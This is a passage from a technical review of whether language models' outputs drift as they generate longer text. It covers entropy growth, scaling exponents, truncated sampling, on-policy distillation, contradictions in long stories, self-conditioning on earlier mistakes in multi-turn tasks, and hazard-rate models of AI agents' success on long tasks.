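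Entropy does not measure quality directly. Basu and colleagues asked 43 people to rate 300-token passages that the small GPT-2 had generated at several levels of predictability. Passages averaging 3 bits of surprise per token got the highest ratings, ahead of those at 4 and 5 bits. In another of their tests, a passage written by a person measured 5.3 bits. A small model may write best when it is more predictable than people, because its less likely choices are often bad.

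### Why the results differ

The three founding studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | Length | What it compares | Sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | 700 tokens | The model's entropy on its own text with its log loss on human text | Plain | Entropy higher by 0.21 to 0.95 nats |
| He and colleagues | 20-word opening and up to 100 more words of context | The model's performance after human text with its performance after its own | Mostly plain | Usually about 1% worse on its own text, with little or no growth |
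| Arora and colleagues | Up to 512 tokens | The model's predictions with those of a fine-tuned GPT-2 | Six methods | Excess error of 25% to 70%, growing with length |

Text length could explain much of the disagreement between Braverman and He. If GPT-2's entropy rose steadily by 0.95 nats over 700 tokens, it would have risen by only about 0.08 nats after 60, increasing the number of plausible next words from about 24 to 26. For the transformer trained on Google Billion Words, the number would have gone from 28.1 to 28.6. He and colleagues could easily have missed a change that small, although the real increase may have been faster at the start. The small effect in their backward-BLEU result could also become important in longer texts. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach about 1.10 after 1,000 words, but contexts of 100 words are too short to tell whether it would.

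The two studies also measured different things. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which can rise well before the text looks worse. BLEU measures overlap with phrases in human text, so it could stay the same while the argument or story stops making sense. He and colleagues scored only the next 20 words, which is too few to show whether an essay is still making a point.

Length does not explain the disagreement between He and Arora as easily. If Arora and colleagues' excess error under plain sampling grew steadily, the error per token would be about 9% higher on the model's own text than on human text after 60 tokens, and 15% higher after 100. EB-C, which is based on a similar comparison, was only about 1% above 1 at both lengths. The two studies measured distance differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap.

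The choice of oracle, the model that judges the text, is a more likely reason. The small network in He and colleagues' experiment was trained on text generated by its oracle, so both had learned the same kind of writing. The GPT-2 in Arora and colleagues' experiment was trained on much more varied text than its oracle. He and colleagues' design therefore better isolates the effect of a model's own context, while Arora and colleagues' covers lengths at which a slow effect would be easier to see. Neither study tracked human ratings of quality across hundreds of tokens, which would be the most direct test of drift.

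### Later measurements

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, of questions generated by a model. With ordinary training, long questions scored significantly worse than short ones. When the model instead predicted each word of a human-written question from the words before it, its accuracy hardly varied with the word's position. The paper attributes the decline mainly to exposure bias.

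However, the raters judged whole questions, so the result does not separate drift from the greater chance that a longer question contains at least one mistake. The model also determined the length of each question, and its longest questions may have been the ones where it was least certain what to ask. A second model, trained with a method called GOLD, kept a fairly stable score at all lengths, which shows that longer questions need not be worse. But the GOLD model may have made fewer mistakes per word, in which case its score would fall more slowly with length even if neither model drifted.

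Cao and colleagues later found the same rise in entropy under plain sampling in much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, while log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

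## Do larger models, truncated sampling and later training remove the drift?

GPT-2's text became much less predictable within a few hundred tokens, yet people now use language models to write reports and programs many times that long. Models have since grown, and developers usually add truncated sampling and further training, so any of these changes might have removed the drift. Cao and colleagues measured how each change affects entropy and found that size helped least.

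### Entropy in larger models

The experiment covered 19 base models, which are trained only to predict text, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They came from four families: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model read the first 128 tokens of a human-written text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, sampling without truncation. The experiment used 5,000 texts from each of three collections: Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming-contest problems.

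Entropy rose as the models wrote while log loss on the human continuations did not, so the gap between the two kept widening.

Cao and colleagues also compared excerpts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at different levels of entropy. Excerpts with about 2.5 nats per token read like ordinary encyclopedia articles. At about 5 nats, a drinks recipe went off topic, mentioning "cuban lemons growing in the homemade garden", and at 7.6 nats the output was a string of stray characters. Excerpts below 1 nat were repetitive or copied from the training data. MAUVE, a statistical measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, also fell when entropy was too high or too low. So the rise in entropy probably lowers quality, although they did not plot quality against position directly.

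### How much size helps

For each model, they subtracted average log loss from average entropy per step. The resulting gap followed a rough power law in the number of parameters N:

$$\text{gap} \propto N^{s}$$

The exponent s measures how fast the gap shrinks as models get larger. If s is −0.10, a model ten times larger still has 79% of the gap. Removing 90% of the gap would take a model with 10 billion times as many parameters, and 10 billion times as much training data if the two are scaled together.

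| Exponent | Where it applies | Change in the gap when the model is 10 times larger | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Prose, older families (Pythia and Llama 2) | None | No amount is enough |
| −0.13 | Prose, newer families (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) | −26% | About 200 times |
| −0.2 | Code, older families | −37% | 32 times |
| −0.35 | Code, newer families | −55% | About 7 times |

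Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models accumulate error in prose about as fast as smaller ones. This fits the older families but is slightly too pessimistic about the newer ones. The largest Qwen model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, which would cut the gap roughly in half at an exponent of −0.13. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers finished training on cleaner and less varied text. If so, part of the improvement comes from the choice of data rather than from size, but most of the developers have not published enough detail to check.

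### The rare-token explanation

Why would size help so little? Cao and colleagues suggest that models derail when they generate something they saw only once in training. They illustrate this with a very simple model that works as follows:

1. In training, it counts how often each word appears in a text of m words.
2. When generating, it draws words at random in proportion to those counts.
3. If it draws a word that it saw only once, it has too little experience of what follows. From then on it draws from a much more random distribution, and never recovers.

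Let q be the chance of drawing such a word at any step, and C the extra entropy after derailing. Average entropy at step t is then

$$H_t = H_0 + \big(1-(1-q)^t\big)\,C \;\approx\; H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

where the approximation holds while qt is small. If q is 0.001 and C is 3 nats, entropy is about 0.3 nats too high at step 100 and 1.9 nats too high at step 1,000.

More training data should make q smaller, because the model will see many of its rare words again. But a larger text also contains new rare words. How these effects balance depends on how quickly word frequencies fall off. In many texts, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{α}$. If α is 1, the 1,000th most common word is 1,000 times rarer than the most common one, and if α is 1.5, it is about 32,000 times rarer. For α above 1 and a large m, classic results in statistics give

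$$q \propto m^{1/α - 1}$$

The stories had an α of 1.114, so 1,000 times as much data would cut q only to about half its value. The code had an α of 1.5, so the same increase would cut q to a tenth. A programming language reuses a small set of keywords, while stories keep introducing new names and unusual words.

These values of α predict exponents of −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for code, close to the −0.13 and −0.35 measured in the newer families. For Wikipedia, α was 0.918, which gives a predicted exponent of +0.089, so the gap would grow slightly with more data. That prediction should not be taken literally, because with an unlimited vocabulary the frequencies can add up to 1 only if α is above 1.

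The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only three collections of text. It also covers only the frequencies of single words, and nearly every word appears many times in the training data of a model with billions of parameters. Cao and colleagues argue, but have not measured, that ideas and situations are distributed in the same way, so some will always appear only once in a model's training data.

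The assumption that the model never recovers is also too strong, given the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed. If a derailed text instead returns to normal with probability r at each step, then by the two-state formula the share of derailed text levels off at q/(q + r), which is about q/r when q is much smaller than r. Entropy would then stop rising, but the excess would still be proportional to q and would shrink just as slowly with more data. The explanation for the slow improvement with size therefore doesn't depend on permanent derailment.

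### Trading diversity for stability

Truncation makes a model less likely to draw a rare token, so it should also reduce the excess entropy. The earlier example had four candidate tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A temperature of 0.8 changes these to about 55%, 29%, 12% and 3%, which lowers entropy from 1.14 to 1.05 nats. But if the original probabilities match how people write, log loss on human text rises from 1.14 to 1.15 nats, because people still choose the fourth token 5% of the time.

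Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Average entropy matched log loss at similar temperatures for small and large models, which may explain why developers truncate large models about as much as small ones.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to respond helpfully to requests, also lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the Qwen family, the effect was stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned ones ended up with too little entropy. But in the Llama 3 family, tuning appeared to increase the error. Cao and colleagues suspect an unresolved problem with the settings of that family's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and other users have also had trouble with Llama 3 models.

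A model can match the averages and still drift, for example if its entropy is 0.3 nats too low at the start of a text and 0.3 nats too high at the end. Detecting this requires measuring entropy position by position in text generated with truncated sampling. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) did this in *LLM Probability Concentration* for models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. With a top-p of 0.9, entropy usually fell as the models wrote, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

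The most likely reason for the opposite result is truncation, which Yang and colleagues applied both when sampling the text and when calculating its entropy. Basu and colleagues had found the same reversal in a small GPT-2. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, entropy jumped, then fell again as the model continued, which is another example of self-recovery.

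A model whose entropy keeps falling, making its text more and more predictable, is also drifting away from human writing, which stays about equally predictable throughout. It drifts towards repetition instead of incoherence. Tuned models start out far more predictable than base models. Early in a response, tuning could reduce the effective number of choices for the next token from about 12 to 1.2.

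That reduces the effect of truncation. Yang and colleagues tested this by having models write out their reasoning before answering the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 | Accuracy with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
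| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The large base model lost 14.5 percentage points when sampled without truncation, while its tuned version lost 2.6. Larger size and tuning both reduced the loss, but neither eliminated it.

The lost diversity matters most when people want many different outputs. Someone who asks for one summary may not care that it avoids unusual words. A developer who generates training data, or samples 100 attempts at a hard problem in the hope that one works, benefits less from a model that keeps producing the same thing.

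### Is the trade-off necessary?

Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of every unlikely token, harmless or not. A better rule would suppress a stray symbol that may make the rest of a story incoherent, but not an unusual surname that is just as unlikely but may lead to normal sentences.

Braverman and colleagues had already proved that a model's entropy can be corrected without raising its log loss. One way is to apply temperature to the probability of the whole text instead of to each token, but this requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Cao and colleagues looked for a method that a computer could run in a reasonable time. They adjust the probability of each candidate token according to what would come after it:

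$$\tilde q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; q(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1+a_t}\; e^{-a_t F(x_{\le t})}$$

Here F is the expected total entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses that token, and $a_t$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 700 tokens remain, with an expected entropy of 3 nats per token after the surname and 5 after the symbol. F is then 2,100 nats for the surname and 3,500 for the symbol. The two tokens were equally likely before the adjustment, but an $a_t$ of only 0.002 makes the symbol about 16 times less likely than the surname.

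The proof works backwards from the last token. At each position, the procedure chooses the $a_t$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Since it can always choose zero, which leaves the model unchanged, log loss cannot rise. At the lowest point, the slope of the log loss is zero, which for this formula means that swapping the human token at that position for one of the model's own leaves the average surprise over the whole text unchanged. Making the swap at every position turns a human text into one written by the model. The average surprise is the log loss before any swaps and the entropy after all of them, so the two are equal, apart from any error in estimating F.

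The obstacle is estimating F, which requires a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token. For 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million predictors. To train each one, a developer would need to have the model finish a large number of texts many times over. The theorem also assumes that the predictors are accurate. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and suggest looking ahead only a few tokens as an approximation. The trade-off is therefore a limitation of current methods, but there is no practical replacement for those methods in large models yet.

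### Training on the model's own text

Another approach is to change the contexts that a model learns from. Bengio and colleagues proposed an early version, scheduled sampling, in 2015. At each position during training, the model randomly receives either the human-written token or one that it predicted, and it receives its own tokens more often as training goes on. However, it still has to predict the next word of the original text. If the text is "I bought a red car" and the model has put "car" in place of "red", it learns to continue with "car" again.

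Ranzato and colleagues' sequence-level training avoids this by having the model write a passage and then scoring it, for example by its overlap with a human-written reference. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) treats these methods as forerunners of today's on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has just written.

Reinforcement learning is one form of on-policy training. The model writes complete answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On-policy distillation is another form. A "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model scores every token of it. According to *Pass the Baton* (2026), this method is now a standard part of the training that follows basic text prediction.

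On-policy distillation minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from ordinary training. With q as the student and p now as the teacher, the chain rule, as *OPRD* (2026) applies it, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{1:T}) \,\|\, p(x_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The contexts in this sum all come from the student, rather than from human text as in the version for ordinary training, so the student trains on the same kind of context it will have when generating. If training could bring the sum to zero, the student would match its teacher on everything it generates, and its errors relative to the teacher could not build up.

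On-policy distillation removes exposure bias in principle, but only relative to the teacher. If the teacher's own text drifts, a perfect student's text will drift in the same way. In practice, developers also tend to simplify the calculation. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, scores each token only by how well it matches the teacher's prediction at that step. It therefore doesn't penalize a token that the teacher rates as likely, even if that token leads the student to make errors later. Thinking Machines reports that taking later tokens into account did not improve performance.

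### What on-policy training achieves

Most of the evidence consists of test scores. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, whose model scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.

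*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation on the teacher's text with distillation on the student's own. When a small student learned from a much larger teacher, it averaged 30.2% on mathematics and programming tests after training on the teacher's text, and 37.2% after training on its own. When the teachers were versions of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning, the averages were 58.1% and 59.3%. A student that already resembles its teacher probably writes similar text, so the mismatch between the text it trains on and the text it generates lowers its scores less.

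Higher scores after on-policy training do not prove that drift was the problem, because the training could simply teach a model to solve harder problems. Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring drift by computing a teacher model's predictions at each position in 2,048 texts written by a student model. The share of texts in which every token so far was among the teacher's top choices fell rapidly, but it would fall with length even if the student never got worse. The teacher's predictions of the next token also became less certain at later positions, which looks more like drift. But without the same measurement on text the teacher wrote, it is hard to say how much of this comes from the student's mistakes.

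That uncertainty causes problems for the method, because the teacher has to score text it would never have written. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how, after a wrong step, a teacher's predictions split between continuing the flawed reasoning and backtracking. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student trained on problems it could not solve came to match its teacher more closely, while its accuracy on new problems fell.

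Developers often respond by leaving out the later part of the text. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found on-policy distillation unstable on long programming tasks. Its developers first trained the student on the teacher's text, then ignored the later part of any answer where the two models' top predictions had diverged. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the whole answer if the student got it right and only the opening otherwise. Liang and colleagues trained on openings of between 64 and 2,048 tokens, from answers that could run to 8,192. This scored 40.3% with the larger teacher and 60.9% with the similar ones, higher than training on complete answers. These results fit poorly with the idea that on-policy training works by correcting drift, since the methods skip the positions where drift should be worst.

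Some evidence suggests that length makes the original mismatch worse. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) found that students trained on longer teacher-written answers had more of their own answers cut off, and attributes this to exposure bias, but longer answers may also belong to harder problems. *DistillLens* (2026) measured exposure bias at different lengths and reduced it substantially with an improved form of teacher-forced distillation, so training on a model's own text is not the only way to reduce it. None of these studies measures quality by position before and after reinforcement learning, which would be the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning removes drift.

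### Very long outputs from recent models

Researchers have begun to measure errors in text far longer than 1,024 tokens, mostly in fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model then looked for contradictions, such as a character whose age changes. OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52.

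The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, so the rate per word stayed about the same. This is slower growth than might be expected, because a longer story contains more facts to contradict. If every new passage had a fixed chance of contradicting each earlier one, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the contradictions. They also clustered around the middle of the stories, whereas drift should produce more of them towards the end.

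Li and colleagues also measured entropy in two Qwen3 models with truncated sampling. It was 12% and 19% higher in passages with contradictions than in the text as a whole. High entropy therefore still goes with errors in newer models, although both may occur where the story is hard to continue. The checker is imperfect. It found 55% of the errors that the researchers had planted in a separate set of stories, compared with 17% for two professional novelists.

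Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the test to 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. They noticed that a model judging a whole novel misses many of its contradictions, so longer stories appear to have fewer errors per word. To avoid this, they counted errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, but let the judge check that passage against everything before it. The models wrote one chapter at a time from an outline. Between chapters, they either rewrote a running summary or updated structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot points. Models that kept notes could also look up and correct earlier chapters.

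| Contradictions per 10,000 words near the end | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The largest increase came between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Much of it may come from how errors were measured, because the last 10,000 words of the shortest stories are the entire story, including opening chapters that have little earlier text to contradict. From 20,000 to 100,000 words, the error rate rose by only 4% to 8% with a summary, and fell with notes. Ratings of writing quality stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 throughout. The judge was another DeepSeek model, which may have favoured DeepSeek's writing, but the results for GPT-5.6 Luna were just as steady.

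*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It measured how closely each chapter of a generated book followed its plan, and the score fell from 65.4% in the second chapter to 50.8% in the last. A chapter can depart from its plan and still be well written, so this is a loss of control over the story more than a clear fall in quality.

These tests also don't cover the situation where drift should be strongest. Each new chapter in Wan and Chen's experiment starts from an outline and a summary or notes, so the model never continues directly from 90,000 words of its own prose. The models had difficulty writing a whole story in one pass even at 10,000 words. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts and 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's came within 20% of that length.

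## Do mistakes in long reasoning and long tasks breed more mistakes?

One wrong step is more likely to ruin a long calculation or programming task than a story. Models would fail more often on longer tasks even if their error rate per step stayed constant. More failures on longer tasks would be drift only if the error rate per step rose because the model was working from its own earlier mistakes.

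A test that scores only the final answer can't show whether the error rate stays constant or rises. Researchers have to score each step separately, and ideally change the earlier steps to see how the later ones change.

### Wrong answers in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did both. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

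The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on.

This could happen because a longer history is harder to use, or because mistakes in the history lead to more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

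This is the clearest evidence in this debate that mistakes can cause drift. The likely reason is that models learn to produce the most probable continuation, and the most probable continuation of a long list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

However, self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the history is correct until then, though it does affect how many mistakes follow. When the 32-billion-parameter model failed within 15 turns, the first mistake must have come from its basic error rate or the growing length of the history.

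Those mistakes need not multiply without limit. Suppose the error rate rises in proportion to the share of earlier steps that were wrong:

$$e_t = a + b f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is that share, a is the error rate with a correct history, and b is the strength of the feedback. If a is 1% and b is 0.5, the average error rate rises to about 1.9% by step 100 and levels off at 2%. For any b below 1, it levels off at a/(1 − b), so if b were 0.9, mistakes would eventually be ten times as common as with a correct history. Real feedback may not be linear, but this example shows that mistakes can lead to more mistakes without causing a collapse.

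By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that when Qwen3 models reason in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stays stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for correct answers instead of probable continuations. Another is that the program running the models deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn more independently. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

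Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and prompting it to check its answers did not fully remove it. Deleting earlier turns from the history helped, but this works only if the model can do without those turns or get the information it needs elsewhere.

Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result implies roughly one uncorrected error per 10,000 additions. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so this test depends less on a strict sequence of steps than most long calculations do.

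### Snowballing false claims

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, had described a similar effect in explanations. On three sets of questions they built, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. For example, a model might answer that 97 is not prime, then add that 97 is 7 × 13. When asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

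So the models often had the knowledge to avoid the false claim, but made it to justify an answer they had already given. Reasoning models usually work through a problem before they answer, so they have no earlier answer to justify, and the 2023 percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) reports what looks like the same problem within a single number. In its tests, models multiplied two five-digit numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. For example, 592 × 392 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 is 4. Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13 when it wrote the whole answer itself, and 0.43 when it was given the correct earlier digits. For Mistral-7B, the probability rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

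Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model may detect that its earlier digits are wrong and then continue in the same way. But the correct digits also indicate how long the answer is. In the 592 × 392 example, the models most often predicted the end of the number instead of a sixth digit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing that one more digit is needed. A comparison with the right number of wrong digits would settle this. Each average also covers only ten problems.

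Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers from newer models. Unsupported claims were more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. They were 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models accumulate errors faster and are less reliable.

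The ratio rose as the models got larger, but the underlying error rate fell. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one dropped from 74% to 29%. Multiplying by the ratios shows that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% for the smallest model to about 50% for the larger one.

The results by position are similar. On one set of questions, Chakrabarti estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much it rose by the end. The last column below combines these two figures.

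| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 63% | 14% | about 72% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 11% | 153% | about 28% |

The larger model's answers got worse faster, but they were still far more accurate at the end. Some of the decline may also come from the order in which a model presents facts. An answer about a scientist may begin with a famous discovery and end with minor appointments, so later claims would be harder to get right even without earlier mistakes. Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same subject. Chakrabarti partly allowed for this by comparing claims only within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but one part of an answer can still be more obscure than another.

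Chakrabarti also tried to stop one unsupported claim from leading to another. After each unsupported claim and before the next claim, the procedure used a stronger model to help suppress tokens on which it and the generating model disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. The procedure kept the average disagreement between the models fixed, but it used the stronger model's knowledge to choose which tokens to suppress, so the improvement doesn't show how much the earlier mistake contributed to the later ones.

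### A theory of snowball errors

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, offer a mathematical account of why errors should grow over a chain of reasoning. They suppose that each written step $r_l$ expresses a hidden thought $t_l$, but loses some of its information. The loss, $H(t_l \mid r_l)$, is the uncertainty about the thought that remains after reading the step. Their snowball error is the sum of these losses over all earlier steps. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives a minimum probability of error at step l:

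$$P(e_l) \ge \frac{1}{\log(|\mathcal{T}_l| - 1)}\left[\frac{1}{l-1}\sum_{i=1}^{l-1} H(t_i \mid r_i) - H_b(e_l)\right]$$

Here $|\mathcal{T}_l|$ is the number of possible thoughts at that step, and $H_b(e_l)$ is a small correction.

The sum is divided by l − 1, so the bound depends on the average loss per step. If every step loses the same amount of information, the snowball error grows but the average stays the same, so this term is no reason to expect later steps to be worse. The bound rises only if later steps lose more information than earlier ones. Gan and colleagues assume this kind of decline to prove the bound, so their proof isn't evidence that the decline happens.

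The evidence comes from three models' answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As answers got longer, their reward scores fell, and so did the estimated amount of information per token that they shared with the reference answers. The shared information fell almost exponentially.

But these measurements compare long answers with short ones, not later steps with earlier steps in the same answer. Harder problems tend to need longer answers and produce more mistakes, so the decline could appear even if errors don't snowball. Gan and colleagues also analysed the results by difficulty level, though problems within a level can still differ in difficulty. The hidden thoughts can't be observed, so the information lost at each step remains unmeasured.

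For convenience, Gan and colleagues also assume that if one step is correct, the next is correct with probability $\lambda e^{-l}$, up to a maximum of 1, where $l$ is the next step's number. The theory then predicts that accuracy collapses as answers get longer. If λ is about 148, the first five steps always succeed, the sixth succeeds 37% of the time and the seventh 14%. A ten-step answer would be entirely correct about 3 times in 10 million, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 2,176 additions. Gan and colleagues say that their later results, which compare ways of generating and selecting many solutions, also hold under a looser assumption.

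### A half-life for AI agents

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, provide a more practical test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This length is measured in human working time, not tokens or steps, and the agent may finish much faster.

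Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. An agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need, which survival analysts call a constant hazard rate. Its chance of success on a task of length t would then be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where h is the agent's half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon. METR estimated this at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The formula gives that model a success rate of about 24% on a two-hour task and 6% on a four-hour task. It predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15.

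Ord argued that this pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that must all succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. In this model, longer tasks fail more often because they contain more subtasks that can fail. This requires no drift, since an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is no more likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

Later data fit the formula less well. It predicts that a model's 80% time horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long. METR estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant hazard rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

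In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate in favour of a curve with one more parameter:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord reports k values of around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The table below shows both formulas applied to GPT-5's 50% time horizon.

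| | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon (METR's estimate: 25 minutes) | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% time horizon | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a task four times as long | 6% | 20% |

Differences between tasks can make the overall hazard rate fall, which looks like the opposite of drift, even when the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of eight hours. Average success falls to 50% at 2.4 hours, to 25% at about 8 hours and to 12.5% at 16 hours. Each halving takes longer than the last because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

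GPT-5's results show that tasks do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

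Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't establish that the hazard rate falls within tasks, because with a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, constant or rising rates could produce a curve that seems to show a falling one. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, and Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data gives some evidence of rising rates in leading models. This conclusion holds only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a complete one-hour task.

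Zhao tested a version of that assumption with chains of simple calculations. Qwen3-8B received either 24 steps or 48 steps beginning with the same 24. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the drop was larger, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it.

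In one of these experiments, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. Zhao calculated these rates only from runs with no earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning on wrong answers can't explain the difference. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the failure rate fell back to about the short-task level. Either the shorter lists or the removal of the model's earlier reasoning could explain the drop. A rising failure rate in a long task therefore doesn't by itself show that earlier mistakes are causing later ones.

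### Correcting mistakes

An agent can correct some of its mistakes and still have a constant hazard rate, if the rate includes only the mistakes it never repairs. Reasoning models can backtrack when a step looks wrong, and further training can make them do so more often. The benefit depends on how often a model fixes wrong work and how often it spoils correct work.

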